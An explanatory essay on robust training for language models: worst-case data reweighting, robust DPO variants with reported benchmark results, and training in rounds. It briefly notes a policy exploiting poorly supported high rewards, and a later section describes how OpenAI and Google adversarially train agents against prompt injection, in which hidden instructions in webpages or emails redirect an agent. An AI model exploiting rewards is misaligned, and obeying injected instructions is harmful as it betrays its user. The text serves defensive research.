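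A text experiment in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) suggests that batch size can matter. A second model sets the training examples' weights, which are then rescaled within each batch. On BiasedSST, a sentiment dataset with a misleading shortcut, worst-case accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of four to 42.3% with batches of 32, compared with 33.0% for ordinary training. The second model still trained alongside the first, but a method that applies the formula to each batch has the same difficulty with small batches, which may contain none of the examples that should get the most weight.

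### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. It minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the other, in log-probability, than a frozen reference model does. By the same mathematics as the reweighting formula, the model that maximises a reward $r$ with a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so developers can write the reward in terms of the model's probabilities and train without a separate reward model.

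Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the exponential weights to DPO and called the result KLDPO. They trained Llama models on preferences from one reward model and tested them on other tasks:

| Model | Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
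| 1B | DPO | 48% | 8% | 35% |
| 1B | KLDPO | 56% | 8% | 32% |
| 3B | DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| 3B | KLDPO | 74% | 19% | 35% |
| 8B | DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| 8B | KLDPO | 75% | 22% | 36% |

The gains are large on two of these tasks, but the 8B model lost eight points on MUSR. The main comparison doesn't include the models' scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have raised those scores more than DPO did, or just lowered them less.

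Some of the temperatures were very low. Xu and colleagues used 0.005 for the 3B model, which gives a pair 7.4 times the weight of another pair whose loss is 0.01 lower. A few pairs could therefore dominate a batch and make the gradient noisier.

Their other method, WDPO, lets the opponent move examples by a small distance instead of changing their weights. It approximates the worst case by adding a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with the input. For both methods, halving the proven bound on the parameter error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

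Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use nearly the same formula with the opposite effect. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-L_i/\beta'}\right)$$

The minus sign in the exponent gives more weight to pairs with low losses. For losses of 1, 2 and 5 with $\beta' = 1$, the weights are 72%, 27% and 1%, and the value is 1.77, below the mean. Wu and colleagues want to protect the model from wrongly labelled pairs, which tend to have high losses. When they swapped the labels on 40% of the pairs used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 61.7% with Dr. DPO and 49.0% with DPO. With no swapped labels, the win rates were 56.7% with Dr. DPO and 54.4% with DPO.

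Both methods are described as robust, but they would treat the same difficult pair in opposite ways. A high loss may come from a minority preference that deserves more weight or from a mistake that deserves less, and developers can't tell which from the loss alone.

*TPO* (2026) handles wrong labels with another exact solution. Swapping the label on a pair with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$. If the opponent can swap a share $\rho$ of the labels for such a pair, the worst-case loss is therefore

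$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\max(m, 0)$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. With the extra term and $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, and a wider margin raises it. *TPO* also perturbs the prompt embeddings, which this formula doesn't cover.

### A supervised loss in place of an adversarial reward

The opponent can also be a reward model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a game in which the language model maximizes its reward and the opponent chooses the reward model. The chosen reward model must fit the human comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise gives the language model's answers the lowest possible reward. This stops the language model from exploiting answers whose high scores have little support in the data.

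They remove the game in two steps. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximisation and the minimisation can be swapped without changing the solution. The best language model for any given reward is then the exponential formula behind DPO. Substituting it leaves a single loss to minimise:

$$\text{DPO loss} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)]$$

The added term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and $\eta$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

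To see why the extra term helps, suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains one comparison, in which A beats B. A model can minimise the DPO loss by never giving B, even if it gives the bad answer C half the time, because the data has no comparison involving C. The fine-tuning term rewards the model for giving A, so the best solution is to give A every time.

In tests with seven-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 compared RPO with DPO on two sets of about 150 prompts and gave RPO win rates of 56% and 54%. The standard error for a test of this size is about four points, so neither result is conclusive alone. RPO also did slightly better than DPO on two chat benchmarks with both models. None of these tests compared RPO with the original game, so they don't show that the game would have been unstable. The proof requires conditions on the set of reward models, such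 as convexity, that neural networks don't generally meet.

Ramesh and colleagues keep the opponent in their group-robust version of DPO and alternate between updating the group weights and updating the model. In the special case where only the last layer is trainable and the loss has a finite target, they instead use weighted regression to solve exactly for the best parameters given the group weights.

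### Running the game in advance

With DoReMi, developers first run the min-max game on a small model. They keep only the resulting data weights and use them to train the large model on the average loss. Oscillation in the small run can't carry over to the large run, but it may result in a poor data mixture.

Averaging the weights over the small run can make the result useful even if the weights never settle. In the two-group example, weights that swing evenly around 50–50 average 50–50, and ordinary training with that average reaches the correct solution at zero. This is not guaranteed to work for neural networks because the model with the best worst-case loss may not minimise the loss under any fixed weights, as the example with models A, B and C showed.

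Fixed data weights are safer than a frozen discriminator in one respect, because the model learns to predict real text and has no reward to exploit. The weights can still go out of date if the large model has different weaknesses from the small one.

### Alternating in rounds

In round-based training, developers search for inputs that make the current model fail, add them to the training data, and retrain. They search for new failures only between retraining runs, so the data stays fixed during each run and retraining is an ordinary minimisation.

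It is important to keep training on the earlier failures. In the two-group example, suppose each round retrains the model only on the group it currently handles worst. Training on one group moves the parameter to −1, which makes the other group the worst, and training on that group moves it to 1. The model then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even though only one player moves at a time.

If each round adds the worst group to the data from earlier rounds, the parameter becomes the average of all the targets so far. It goes from −1 to 0, then to −1/3, back to 0, and to −1/5, so the swings shrink over time. Keeping the earlier data protects against forgetting, as the replay buffer did for RARO. A real model won't follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows that working in rounds isn't enough to prevent cycling.

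### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

Both companies have described training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or other content that an AI agent reads. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses in the ChatGPT Atlas browser's agent. According to company statements quoted by ITPro, the attacker learns from its successes and failures. OpenAI then trains updated agents against its "best automated attacker", prioritizing attacks that currently work. TechInformed reports that one search uncovered a new class of attack and that OpenAI then released an adversarially trained model.

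These statements show that both the attacker and the agent learn, but not whether OpenAI updates the two together or trains each agent against a saved attacker. The phrase "best automated attacker" suggests that the company chooses from several finished attackers, which would fit training in rounds, but this is an inference.

Google's descriptions point more clearly to training in rounds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates fixed attacks, then attacks that adapt to the defences, and then turns to adversarial fine-tuning. SecurityWeek describes the process as continuously identifying attacks and then fine-tuning the model not to respond to them. Google states that training on adversarial data significantly improved the defences of its Gemini 2.5 models. That statement refers to data the company had already collected,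 but it doesn't rule out an attacker that also learned during fine-tuning.

### Does instability explain the practice?

These company statements emphasise that the threat keeps changing, and none gives unstable training as a reason for working in rounds. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. If attackers keep inventing new methods, developers need new rounds of training even when simultaneous updates are stable.

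Xu and colleagues state that the min-max objective is so hard to optimise at language-model scale that standard alternating methods are "unstable and impractical". Their main experiments compare KLDPO and WDPO with DPO and include no alternating method, so they don't test this claim. They also give a simpler reason for avoiding alternation, which is that their opponent chooses a whole data distribution, which has no parameters for a gradient step to update. The alternating updates of Ramesh and colleagues and the attacker-defender self-play described earlier both worked, which counts against calling such methods impractical. Companies may have seen failures they haven't published, but that is speculation.

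Developers may avoid training against a live attacker because it takes so much computation. An attack on a browser agent can take hundreds of steps, and the agent has to carry them out before anyone knows whether the attack worked. Developers can reuse a saved attack for several models and check it before adding it to the training data. Computation is a weaker explanation for why developers don't routinely reweight data, since reweighting adds so little of it. In 2020, Levy and colleagues blamed the slow adoption of DRO on a lack of scalable methods, but most of the language model methods described here came later.

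Lower average performance better explains why developers might avoid worst-case data weights. In the BiasedSST experiment, worst-case training with batches of 32 raised worst-case accuracy by 9.4 points over ordinary training but lowered average accuracy from 92.4% to 89.8%. A company that compares models by their average benchmark scores would choose ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be "overly conservative" and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst case and the average.

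There is also no agreement on which worst case to prepare for. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers robust DPO, notes that what the model is protected against depends on the kind of change the opponent can make, as well as its size. For example, KLDPO raises the weight of difficult pairs, while Dr. DPO lowers it. The worst case is easier to define for prompt injection, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction has clearly failed. That could explain why companies openly describe training on the worst cases of prompt injection, while pretraining still minimises the average loss. Instability alone wouldn't predict this difference, but the companies haven't confirmed either explanation.

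Developers could test whether training in rounds is more stable by training the same agent in two ways with the same computing budget. One version would face a saved attacker that developers replace after each round, and the other would face an attacker that updates at every step. Both would keep their old attacks, so that forgetting couldn't be mistaken for an effect of simultaneous updates. If the second version oscillated or collapsed across several seeds and the first didn't, stability alone would be a good reason to train in rounds.
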